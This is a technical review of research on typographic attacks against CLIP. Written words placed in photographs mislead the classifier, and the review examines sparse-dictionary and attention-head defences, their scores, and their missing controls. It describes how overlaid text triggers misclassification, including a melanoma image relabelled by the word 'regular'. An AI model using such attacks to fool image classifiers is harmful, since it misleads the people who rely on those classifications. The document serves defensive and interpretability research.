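In their abstract, Joseph and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art performance on defense against typographic attacks". On its own, the ablation leads only on PAINT, a set of 110 photographs. The scores of 67% and 66% must therefore correspond to 74 and 73 correct answers, a lead of one photograph. On Disentangling, the ablation is behind Defense-Prefix by about seven photographs. In the results section, the researchers describe the method more modestly, as competitive on the other two sets.

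The claim better fits the combination of both defences, which no other row in the table beats. The combination ties with Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and with the ablation on PAINT, and is clearly ahead only on Disentangling.

The table also leaves out an older competitor, the linear projection by Materzyńska and colleagues. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, it scored 77.8% on Disentangling, compared with 71.9% for Defense-Prefix, but Defense-Prefix did better on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues later called the ablation's performance comparable to that of Defense-Prefix, which is a fair reading of the numbers. They left the method out of their own comparison, citing the availability of its code.

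The size of the improvement matters more than the ranking for the question of words and objects. A gain of 25 points on Disentangling means that much of the written words' influence in that set passes through a small group of latents. Joseph and colleagues chose these latents using text that software had added to pictures, but switching them off also helps on the test sets, which contain photographs of real notes and tags. The selection images had no added notes, so the gain is unlikely to come from latents for sticky notes. At least some of the 495 probably respond to lettering in several forms.

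Switching off the 495 latents does not remove all of the writing's influence. Adding Defense-Prefix to the ablation raised accuracy on Disentangling from 79% to 88%, which is about 15 more photographs classified correctly. Defense-Prefix has little effect on average accuracy when there is no attack, so the writing was probably still causing most of those 15 errors after the ablation.

The gains of only 6 points on RTA-100 and 4 on PAINT are harder to explain. CLIP may get some of these photographs wrong for reasons unrelated to the text, such as a small or distant object. Photographs of the same objects without tags would show whether this is the case, but the comparison does not include any. Joseph and colleagues also do not report how often CLIP chose the written word.

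### What an average can miss

The first selection rule averages over all the added words, which favours latents that respond to many of them. Suppose there are 100 equally likely words. A latent that fires at 20 on one word and at zero on everything else raises the mean by 20/100 = 0.2, so the rule rejects it at $\tau = 1$. A latent that fires at 5 on any lettering raises the mean by 5, so the rule keeps it, even though its strongest response is a quarter as large.

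In general, if a latent's activation rises by $a$ for a fraction $p$ of the words, its mean rises by $pa$, so it passes the threshold $\tau$ when $a > \tau/p$. A latent that responds to only one word in 100 would need an activation above 100. The example is probably close to the real experiment, because Azuma and Matsui take their attack words from the names of the other classes in the dataset, and Joseph and colleagues follow their set-up. Each of ImageNet-100's 100 class names would then appear on about 1% of the copies.

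The table applies the rule to five invented latents.

| Latent | Rise when it responds to the added text | Share of words | Rise in mean | Kept at τ = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any lettering | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | Yes |
| One word | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | No |
| Ten related words | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | Yes |
| Dogs and the word "dog" | 3.9 | 1% | 0.04 | No |
| Book covers and any lettering | 3 | 100% | 3.0 | Yes |

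The fused latent for dogs and the word "dog" has the same activations as the one in the five-image comparison. Photographs of dogs do not help it pass the rule, because they are in both sets and raise both means equally. Only the word can make the means differ, and it appears on one copy in 100. The rule will therefore miss most fused latents that join a particular object to its name, which matter most for deciding whether the dictionary separates written words from depicted objects.

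The latent for book covers is an example of the opposite error. It responds to a depicted object but passes because it also responds to any writing. The rule measures only how much a latent's activation rises when text appears, not whether objects activate it too. Printed text also adds coloured strokes and hides part of the picture, so a latent that responds to those changes could pass too. A third set of copies, with meaningless marks in place of the words, would help identify such latents.

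Latents that prefer one word seem to be common, at least in another kind of dictionary. Liu and colleagues printed 100 different words on photographs and looked at one late layer of ViT-B/16. Of the latents there that fire on text, 69% had the same word in at least half of their ten most activating images. Such a latent may respond more weakly to other words, but averaging over all 100 would understate its response to the word it prefers.

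If the rule favours latents for lettering in general, it is surprising that removing them helps so much. A latent that fires equally on all lettering carries no information about which word is present, because it adds the same vector to the activation whether the note says "dog" or "chair". Removing it could correct a wrong answer such as "book" or "street sign", but it would change the score for "dog" by the same amount whichever of the two words was on the note. So if CLIP had answered with the written word in most of the errors that the ablation corrected, the 495 latents must jointly carry information about which word it was.

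They could do this even if none of them is specific to a single word. For example, ten latents could each fire at 5 on a different half of the 100 words. Each would raise the mean by 2.5 and pass the rule, and together they could produce up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ activity patterns, more than enough to give every word its own. Alternatively, the similarity step may have brought in latents for single words. Counting how many words each of the 495 latents responds to would distinguish these explanations.

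### The missing controls

Joseph and colleagues also tested their method on two tasks without typographic attacks: classifying celebrities' gender without relying on hair colour, and classifying birds without relying on the background. As controls for both tasks, they ablated randomly chosen latents and the model's own neurons. The appendix contains no such controls for typographic attacks.

Random latents would be an easy control to beat. If the dictionary keeps 64 latents active at a time, a random set of 495 would include only about

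$$64\times\frac{495}{49{,}152}\approx 0.64$$

of the active ones on average. Zeroing the set would often change nothing. In the test with celebrities, random ablation moved overall accuracy by at most 0.14 points under the stricter of the two ways of choosing latents. A harder control would use 495 latents that are active just as often and as strongly on the attacked images, but whose activations do not rise when text appears. The calculation also shows why "1% of the dictionary" can be misleading: the 495 latents could make up a large share of those active on an image with writing.

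A test on the model's own neurons would show whether the dictionary is necessary. Materzyńska and colleagues' projection achieved a slightly larger gain on Disentangling without a dictionary, although the two experiments may have used different CLIP weights. The dictionary's advantage may be a smaller loss on ImageNet photographs, 0.7 points compared with about 6 for the projection. One likely reason is that the projection removes the same directions from every image, while zeroing a latent affects only the images on which it fires.

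### Object latents among the 495

The ablation does not show that each of the 495 latents is a pure word latent. Some could be fused latents, or object latents whose directions overlap slightly with the direction of a text latent.

The small loss on ImageNet is some evidence that the 495 latents don't include many important object latents. If they included the only latents for many classes, accuracy would have fallen much further. But 0.7 points is a net loss of about 350 pictures in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000, and those pictures could be concentrated in a few classes. The dictionary might also have several latents for the same object, so that CLIP still recognises a dog after losing one of them. A lost picture also doesn't necessarily mean that an object latent was switched off, since reading text helps CLIP recognise some ImageNet classes, such as menus and book jackets.

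Joseph and colleagues show prominent text in images that strongly activate some of the chosen latents. But as with the fused latent for dogs, a latent may also respond more weakly to something that doesn't appear in its top images. A direct check would be to run the five-image comparison on each of the 495 latents, then repeat the ablation with only the word latents. Zeroing the latents one at a time would show how much each contributes to the effect. If 20 of them produced most of the 25-point gain, we would learn very little about the other 475 from the result.

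## Final-layer latents that link a class name to text in the image

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much individual latents push CLIP towards a wrong answer for a given image and class name. In ImageNet photographs with no attack text added, it found 21 cases in which a latent linked to writing in the picture raised the score of the wrong class.

Because the search went class by class, it could pick up latents for single words, which Joseph and colleagues' rule tends to miss.

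### Estimating one latent's contribution

Dreyer and colleagues trained Top-K dictionaries of 30,000 latents, with 64 active at a time, for four vision transformers: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and the largest, ViT-H/14. Training took about three passes through ImageNet. They applied each dictionary to the class token after the last block, so the results do not show which layers detect the letters, as with the 495 latents.

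None of these models uses OpenAI's original weights. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the largest DataComp set, but the largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

Let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the image embedding $e$ and the vector $t$ for a class name. The contribution of latent $j$ is the amount by which $s$ would fall if the latent's activation $f_j$ were zero. Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for every latent, so Dreyer and colleagues approximate it with the gradient, which gives all the contributions at once:

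$$R_j = s - s\big|_{f_j=0} \;\approx\; f_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_j}$$

A simpler method, the logit lens, takes the latent's direction, passes it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection to get a vector $u_j$, and measures the cosine between $u_j$ and $t$. The result is the same for every image, even one on which the latent is silent. Dreyer and colleagues show how the two measures are related. If the bias in the final normalisation is small,

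$$R_j \approx c_j\,f_j\,\big[\cos(u_j,t) - s\,\cos(u_j,e)\big]$$

where $c_j$ is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The first term in the brackets is the logit lens score. The second is a correction for what the image embedding already contains. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and adding more of a latent barely turns an embedding that already points the same way.

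In an invented example, an image has $s = 0.25$ and two latents each have a logit lens score of 0.20. The first has a cosine of 0.1 with the image embedding, so its bracket is 0.20 − 0.025 = 0.175. The second has a cosine of 0.8, so its bracket is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and it contributes nothing. A third latent with a logit lens score of 0.15 and the same cosine of 0.8 has a bracket of −0.05, so removing it would raise the class score even though its direction resembles the class name's vector.

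To check the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and zeroed the ten latents with the highest estimated contributions, one after another. A good ranking makes the class score fall quickly. They also started with every latent at zero and restored them in order. On ViT-L/14, activation times gradient produced the largest drop and the fastest recovery.

The advantage over the logit lens comes largely from including the activation. Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation, without the correction, did about as well as the corrected estimate in the deletion tests but often fell behind when latents were restored. The estimates also depend on the images. When the researchers ranked latents using random images instead of images of the class, the plain logit lens did best.

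### Flagging an unexpected contribution

Some latents should contribute to the score for "pizza" on photographs of pizzas. The search was for latents that contribute much more to that score on some other picture, such as a restaurant front with "pizza" on the sign.

Dreyer and colleagues took every fifth image in ImageNet's training set, roughly 200 per class. For each class, they calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every latent's contribution on the class's own images. They then collected images from other classes that scored above the class's mean score minus 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 93% of the class's own images would pass that bar, so these outsiders look to CLIP much like members. For each one they computed

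$$z = \frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

and flagged latents with $z$ above 3 and at least ten non-zero activations. They inspected the flagged latents by hand.

The table applies the rule to five invented latents and the restaurant sign. Contributions to the "pizza" score are in hundredths of a cosine.

| Latent | Mean on pizza photos | Standard deviation | On the sign | z | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
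| Object latent for pizzas | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | No |
| Word latent for "pizza" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 | Yes |
| Fused, stronger on pizzas | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | No |
| Fused, stronger on the word | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Object latent for shop signs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | Yes |

The fused latent that is stronger on pizzas escapes because its contribution on the sign is normal for the class. How often a latent fires on the class's own photographs matters too. Suppose it contributes the same amount $c$ on a fraction $p$ of them and nothing on the rest. Its mean is $pc$ and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If it also contributes $c$ on the sign, then

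$$z = \frac{c-pc}{c\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is above 3 only when $p$ is below 10%. A latent that responds equally to pizzas and to the word "pizza" therefore goes unflagged unless it fires on fewer than one pizza photograph in ten.

The search is good at finding word latents and poor at finding fused ones, so flagging few fused latents would not be evidence that the dictionary has few of them. The search can still miss a word latent if the word appears in many of the class's own photographs, and it can flag a fused latent that responds to an unusual form of the object.

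The shop-sign latent responds to a depicted object that tends to carry writing. The $z$-score alone cannot distinguish it from a latent that responds to the letters, so the manual inspection matters.

### Text in images among the failure cases

Dreyer and colleagues ran the search on ViT-B/16 and sorted what they found into four groups. The counts add up to 232.

Some cases involve words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Others involve compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match only part of the name. In a third group, CLIP relies on a spurious correlation with something that often accompanies the object, and the last group involves text in the image.

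Dreyer and colleagues used the pictures behind these cases to test all the models. For each class, they measured how well CLIP's score separates real members from the misleading pictures, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen real member scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading picture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More detailed prompts changed the AUC by the following amounts, with standard errors.

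| Group | Cases found | Templates | Longer class description | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words with two meanings | 76 | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in images | 21 | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

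The baseline is the bare class name, cut at the first comma. Templates put the name into phrases such as "an image of a pizza", and the resulting text vectors are averaged. Templates made a noticeable difference only in the group for text in images, though the gain of 0.063 is less than two standard errors. Templates and longer descriptions together gave a more convincing gain of 0.117, or about 12 more correctly ordered pairs in 100.

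Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the extra characters in a longer prompt weaken its match with short text in an image. The similar gain from longer class descriptions fits this explanation. But "an image of a pizza" also reads more like a photo caption than "pizza" does, which could move the text vector towards depicted pizzas. Adding the same number of irrelevant characters to the class name would help distinguish the two explanations.

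Larger models separated real members from misleading pictures better overall. This seems to conflict with Ilharco and colleagues' finding that larger CLIP models are more susceptible to typographic attacks. However, most of the misleading pictures came from a search for unexpectedly high scores on ViT-B/16, so another model could do better on them just by making different mistakes. The pictures also come from ImageNet, where writing is part of the scene, whereas an attack adds a wrong word to a clear picture of an object. A fairer comparison would repeat the search on every model and pool the pictures.

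A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings handled text in images significantly better than CLIP did with text prompts. The embeddings must therefore contain information that distinguishes many real objects from the misleading writing, and comparing them with a class name uses that information poorly. This agrees with the separable directions that Materzyńska and colleagues found. Because some of the error arises in the comparison with the text vector, a class score distorted by writing does not imply that a latent has merged a word with its object.

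### Letters, car logos and the word "regular"

For the flagged cases, Dreyer and colleagues show sets of 16 pictures, each set labeled with the latent's number and the class name. Readers cannot tell from these sets whether a latent is fused, because the search excludes every picture that ImageNet assigns to the class. A set for "pizza" would contain no pictures from the pizza class, even if pizzas activated the latent strongly. Readers would need to see the latent's response to ordinary photographs of the class, which the researchers had already computed to find $\mu_j$.

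A second search, which did not start from classification errors, gives a better idea of what individual text-related latents respond to. In ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues looked for latents that had a mean activation above 3.0 on their top 20 images and whose top images did not closely match any category name in the larger ImageNet-21k. They found latents for image captions (number 1149) and watermarks (5581), among others. Captions and watermarks can appear over any subject, so these are good candidates for word latents that respond to lettering in general. The caption latent might instead respond to the plain strip behind many captions, which could be tested with images containing an empty strip.

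Latent 9941 responds to the letter "O" and the number "0". The two have different meanings but nearly the same shape, which suggests that the latent tracks shape. Rings and dinner plates have that shape too, so the label "O/0" could fit either a latent for printed characters or one for round outlines in general. If plain circles activate the latent as strongly as printed characters do, it is a latent for round outlines and has little to do with writing.

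Latent 9117, for car logos, is a harder case. A badge can include a brand name, and it usually appears on a car. The latent could respond to the lettering, the emblem, or the front of a particular make of car, and photographs of cars with badges would activate it in all three cases. A test would need separate images of the brand name in plain type, the emblem without letters, and the car without its badge. If both the plain name and the car without its badge activated the latent, it would be fused.

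Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, changed a latent's activation in WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. Overlaying the word "regular" on a picture of a melanoma made the model misclassify it, and latent 30496 contributed most to the error. Setting that latent to zero restored the correct answer.

This is direct evidence that the latent helped cause the mistake. Labarta and colleagues describe it as responding to text, but one word on one picture cannot show how specific the response is. The latent might respond to lettering of any kind or to the word "regular" in particular. Dermatologists use that word to describe the even pattern of many harmless moles, so the latent might instead respond to both the word and the pattern. Overlaying "chair" on the same melanoma would test whether it responds to any lettering, and a regular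 mole with no writing would test whether it responds to the pattern.

### Contribution and detection

Like Gandelsman and colleagues' word lists for neurons, the contribution $R_j$ describes a latent's effect, not what makes it fire. Separate latents for crane birds, construction cranes and the written word "crane" could each add the same amount to the score for "crane", given suitable images.

A latent's contribution can also change while its response to images stays the same. In a study of melanoma detection, Dreyer and colleagues found that latent 2703 responds to red colouring. At first, it counted as evidence against melanoma in a linear classifier. After the researchers retrained the classifier to rely less on background colour, leaving the dictionary unchanged, the same latent counted as weak evidence for melanoma. Similarly, in zero-shot classification, changing the prompt from "pizza"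 to "an image of a pizza" changes each latent's contribution but none of the activations.

Switching off a latent confirms its effect but does not identify what it detects. Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for adjusting CLIP's latents and asked them to investigate two kinds of error, one a typographic attack on ViT-B/32. Seven recognised the attack, but all eight corrected both kinds of error, including people who had not worked out what was wrong or which latent was responsible.

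### Why a word latent can look uninterpretable

Dreyer and colleagues judged whether a latent has a clear meaning using a clarity score, the average similarity between the embeddings of the latent's top 20 images. In the ViT-L/14 dictionary, 17,455 latents had enough non-zero activations to analyze, and most of them had unexpectedly low clarity.

A perfectly consistent word latent can get a low clarity score because its top images may share only the writing. Suppose the word accounts for 20% of the squared length of each image's embedding and the rest comes from unrelated, perpendicular scenes. The average similarity between the images is then 0.2. If a shared dog accounts for 70% instead, the average is 0.7. Dreyer and colleagues count scores below 0.4 as low and scores of 0.6 or more as high, so in this invented example the word latent looks incoherent and the dog latent looks clear. Liu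 and colleagues exploit this effect by treating low clarity as a sign that an attention head responds to text.

Rare words make the problem worse. If a word appears in only six ImageNet pictures, at least 14 of the latent's top 20 images must lack that word, and any weak activations on them will lower the latent's clarity further.

Low clarity is still poor evidence that a latent responds to words, because many low-scoring latents probably have no consistent meaning. Clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the latents fired on their top images, so low-scoring latents also tend to fire weakly. Latents that fire strongly despite low clarity are better candidates for word latents.

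Another weakness is that the automatic labels may not distinguish a written word from the object it names. Dreyer and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a latent's top images and chose the ImageNet-21k category name that best matched the average. They computed these embeddings with MobileCLIP-S2, a smaller model of the same type as CLIP, and acknowledge that it may have its own biases. If it also responds to text in images, twenty pictures of the written word "pizza" could get the label "pizza", just as twenty photographs of the food would.

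## Separate dictionaries for each attention head

The dictionaries of the last two experiments describe CLIP's state after the final layer, which already combines the contributions of all the attention heads. If some heads carry words and others carry objects, that sum hides the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for word latents and object latents in each head's output, before CLIP adds the outputs together. They found heads whose latents respond mainly to lettering, and suppressing those heads raised average accuracy on attacked images by 15 to 37 points, depending on the test set. They have much weaker evidence that finding these heads requires separate dictionaries.

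### One encoder per head

Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector of 64 numbers for every token. CLIP joins the 12 vectors end to end, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream. An ordinary dictionary for an attention layer takes the whole joined vector as input, so a latent can depend on any combination of heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind on language models in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

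Liu and colleagues instead gave every head its own encoder:

$$z = \sigma\big([\,W_1x_1,\;W_2x_2,\;\dots,\;W_hx_h\,] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is the encoder for that head, and $z$ lists the activations of all the latents. Each latent receives input from only one of the 12 heads. All heads share a decoder, which adds up the directions of the active latents. Training brings the sum $\hat{o}$ close to $o = W_Ox$, the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream. This network is called a transcoder because it predicts a later quantity from an earlier one instead of reconstructing its own input, as an autoencoder does.

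With an expansion factor of 16, each head of ViT-B/16 has 1,024 latents and each layer has 12,288. Top-K selection ranks the latents of all the heads together and keeps the $K = 128$ most active. Although the heads have separate encoders, lettering that activates many latents in one head can therefore displace a weakly active object latent in another.

The researchers trained a transcoder for every layer in the last fifth of each model, using ImageNet pictures without their labels. In ViT-B/16 that means the last two of 12 layers.

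### The Clarity Score

To find the heads that carry text, Liu and colleagues scored every latent in two ways and averaged the scores over each head. The first is the Clarity Score from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which Dreyer and colleagues had also used to judge their latents. If $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are the CLIP embeddings of the $N$ images that activate latent $c$ most, then

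$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The table works this out for three invented latents with four images each, which gives six pairs.

| Latent | Top images | Cosines of the six pairs | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object latent | Four dogs | 0.70 for every pair | 0.70 |
| Word latent | Four unrelated scenes with lettering | 0.25 for every pair | 0.25 |
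| Fused latent | Two dogs, two scenes with the word "dog" | 0.70, 0.25, and 0.20 four times | 0.29 |

The fused latent looks almost the same as the word latent. If it responded a little more strongly to dogs, its top four images could all show dogs, and it would score 0.70, like the object latent. So no value of the score identifies a fused latent.

According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, abstract concepts and distracting backgrounds also lower clarity. To reduce the effect of backgrounds, the paper's method crops each image to the part that activates the unit. But varied backgrounds are useful for finding text because they give word latents their low scores, and cropping to the letters would probably remove much of that variety.

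### The Text Attribution Score

The second score measures how much of a latent's input comes from patches with text. Computing it requires pictures with text at a known position. These are ImageNet pictures shrunk to 80% of their width or height, with a random word printed in the free strip, where it covers no part of the object.

Let $a_j$ be the share of the class token's attention that goes to token $j$. Let $g_j$ be the amount that token $j$ would contribute to the latent if it received all of the attention. The head's total contribution to the latent is then $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. The attribution of token $j$ is the rate at which $b$ grows as the head's raw attention score for that token, $s_j$, increases:

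$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

This is positive when the token contributes more than the weighted average. Liu and colleagues replace negative values with zero and take the mean over the text patches, $T$, and over all other patches, $O$. The normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS) is

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T+O}$$

Suppose an image has four patches and the class token gives no attention to itself. The text patch gets 0.4 of the attention and has $g = 5$. The others get 0.2 each and have $g$ values of 4, 0 and 0. Then $b = 0.4\times5 + 0.2\times4 = 2.8$. The attribution is 0.4 × (5 − 2.8) = 0.88 for the text patch, 0.2 × (4 − 2.8) = 0.24 for the next one, and negative for the remaining two. This gives $T = 0.88$, $O = 0.24/3 = 0.08$ and an nTAS of 0.92.

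Attention alone can be misleading. If the text patch had $g = 1$ instead of 5, it would still get 40% of the attention, but $b$ would be 1.2, the patch's attribution would be negative, and the nTAS would be zero. *Dyslexify* ranks heads by the share of attention on text patches, so it would treat the two cases alike.

The nTAS does not measure how strongly a latent fires, because multiplying every $g$ by ten leaves it unchanged. It also does not show which word matters, or whether the letters need to form a word.

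### Example latents from the ends of the scale

Liu and colleagues distinguish lexical latents, which fire on rendered text in otherwise unrelated pictures, from semantic latents, which fire on pictures of similar objects. They show two of each from the same layer of ViT-B/16. The two lexical latents, in heads 7 and 8, both have an nTAS of 0.92, with clarity scores of 0.23 and 0.27. The two semantic latents, both in head 4, have nTAS values of 0.07 and 0.08 and clarity scores of 0.70 and 0.72. Lexical latents respond to product labels, book lettering, watermarks and engraved plaques, while other semantic latents respond to mallards and film cameras.

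A red overlay on each picture marks the patches with high attribution. On the lexical examples, the red falls on the letters, which is better evidence of a response to writing than the top images alone. For instance, if a latent's top images all show labelled bottles, the overlay can help distinguish a response to the label from a response to the bottle.

However, the examples come from the ends of the nTAS scale. The researchers chose the lexical latents with the highest nTAS in heads they had already classed as lexical. The semantic latents have low nTAS and come from the top tenth by clarity in the layer's other heads. Latents with middling nTAS would not appear in either group, however common they were, so the panels cannot show how many latents are fused.

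High clarity does not rule out fusion either. A latent whose top images all show film cameras might also respond, more weakly, to the maker's name or the bare word "camera".

Liu and colleagues also state that individual heads have dictionaries "overwhelmingly composed of either type". Most of their evidence is averages over whole heads. In the late layers of all five models they tested, heads with lower clarity tend to have higher nTAS. The two scores are measured differently, so their agreement suggests that the heads really do differ. But an average nTAS of 0.5 could come from 1,024 fused latents or from 512 word latents and 512 object latents. A histogram of the latents' scores within each head would roughly distinguish these cases.

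### Suppressing the lexical heads

Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads to test whether those heads cause typographic errors. In one version, they chose heads whose clarity was at least one standard deviation below their layer's average. In the other, they chose heads with nTAS above a threshold set using a small set of synthetic attacks. In each chosen head, they moved all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself, so the head carried nothing from the patches to the class token, whether the patches showed letters or parts of an object.

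This intervention uses the dictionary only to choose the heads and does not set any latents to zero. The results are therefore evidence about heads and only indirectly about latents.

The researchers tested five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. They used the three sets of photographed attacks and 5,000 ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model had added a wrong class name on a surface such as a neon sign, billboard or speech balloon. The table shows the five models' average accuracy, in per cent, at identifying the depicted object. The clean pictures come from ImageNet-100.

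| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by nTAS | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| nTAS, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

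The largest gain was for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling with heads chosen by clarity, where accuracy rose 46.9 points, from 39.4% to 86.2%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 39.4 to 54.4 points. The least certain clarity result is the 6.4-point gain for ViT-L/14 on PAINT, which has an interval of −2.7 to 15.5.

The table's comparison with Defense-Prefix is inexact because, on Disentangling, the percentages for Liu and colleagues' own methods are consistent with a set of 160 images, while those for Defense-Prefix are consistent with a set of 180. The undefended models average 46% here, compared with about 51% in an earlier paper by the same team whose percentages are consistent with 180 images. The smaller set therefore seems harder, which would put the new method at a disadvantage.

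On clean pictures, choosing heads by clarity lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points in four of the models. In ViT-bigG/14, accuracy fell 3.3 points, from 85.4% to 82.1%, although the abstract gives the loss as "up to 1%". Choosing heads by nTAS lowered the same model's accuracy by only about 0.7 points. The most likely explanation is that some low-clarity heads in ViT-bigG/14 carry information about objects, with or without information about text.

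### Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large

The adaptive rows in the table come from a version that decides separately for each image. Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the length of the vector that head $i$ adds to the class token on image $x$, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be its mean and standard deviation on clean pictures. The method suppresses a selected head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

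For example, if a head's output normally has a length of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of $\theta = 1$ suppresses it only on images where the length is above 2.5. The researchers chose $\theta$ for each model using half of the edited ImageNet pictures.

This reduced the loss on clean images for ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also weakened the protection. The gain for ViT-H/14 fell from 46.9 points to 38.1, presumably because some written words do not raise the output of the selected heads above the threshold.

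On the edited ImageNet pictures, though, the adaptive version improved ViT-bigG/14 by 14.6 points instead of 12.8. Leaving some of the selected heads switched on helped CLIP recognise objects even in attacked pictures, further evidence that these heads carry information about more than text.

### Twenty random choices of heads

Suppressing any late head might weaken the influence of text, so Liu and colleagues ran a control. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points.

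| Model | Edited ImageNet, random mean | Edited ImageNet, best random set | Edited ImageNet, chosen by clarity | Clean, random mean | Clean, chosen by clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | −5.1 | +11.8 | +18.6 | −11.6 | −0.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | −0.8 | +11.7 | +14.6 | −8.2 | −0.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | +7.9 | +16.5 | +23.3 | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +4.8 | +16.4 | +18.5 | −3.9 | −0.8 |
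| ViT-bigG/14 | −3.7 | +12.6 | +12.8 | −8.9 | −3.3 |

Heads chosen by clarity beat the best of the 20 random sets on all five models. If clarity were no better than chance, this would happen on any one model about once in 21 tries, so the result across all five is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters. The lead on ViT-bigG/14 is only 0.2 points, but the average random set lowered accuracy on that model.

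Intervening on one random set of heads lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on clean pictures by 62 points, so some late heads are essential for recognising objects. Intervening on the heads chosen by clarity in the same model lowered it by only 0.4 points, so CLIP needs little of the information in those heads to classify ordinary photographs.

### Whether an ordinary dictionary has to merge words and objects

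Liu and colleagues argue that a single dictionary over all the heads must produce fused latents. If head 3 represents depicted dogs and head 9 represents the written word "dog", a latent for the whole concept of a dog has to draw on both heads. It then fires on both photographs and the word, so its top images are a mixture with low clarity. A latent confined to head 3 cannot combine the two signals.

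This works only if the ordinary dictionary learns a single latent for the whole concept, which its design does not require. It could learn one latent that draws only on head 3 and another that draws only on head 9, because an encoder for the joined vector can reproduce any set of separate encoders by setting the remaining weights to zero.

Training can even favour two separate latents. Suppose the signals for the animal and the word are perpendicular, both have length 1, and they appear in different pictures. Two separate latents reconstruct every picture perfectly with one active latent each time. A merged latent halfway between the signals also needs one active latent per picture, but its cosine with each signal is 0.71, so it leaves half of the squared length unexplained. Merging saves an active latent only when the word and the animal appear together, as on the bag of dog food. How often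 an ordinary dictionary merges them therefore depends on its training pictures, and finding out requires counting the fused latents.

Kissane and colleagues joined the heads so that their dictionary could learn signals that several heads carry together. Such signals seem to be common in language models. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke attention layers into thousands of small units and found that about 25% of them were spread over more than one of the original heads. One unit that helps predict a repeated "you" was divided almost equally between two heads. Separate encoders would need two latents for such a signal, and each would receive only part of it.

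### The comparison at equal size

Liu and colleagues tested their design against an ordinary transcoder with the same number of latents, the same $K$ and the same training data. The ordinary transcoder reconstructs the attention output better. In ViT-B/16 it leaves 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.8% to 12.0% for the version with separate encoders. In ViT-H/14 it leaves 10.7% to 21.4% unexplained, compared with 13.6% to 25.8%.

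They then compared how well each dictionary identifies the heads that cause errors. To measure a head's true effect, they suppressed it alone and recorded how much accuracy CLIP regained on attacked pictures. The table gives the rank correlation between this effect and each score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns give the accuracy gain in points from suppressing the chosen heads together, where measured.

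| Score for ranking heads | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 | Gain, B/16 | Gain, H/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nTAS, separate encoders | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| nTAS, ordinary dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
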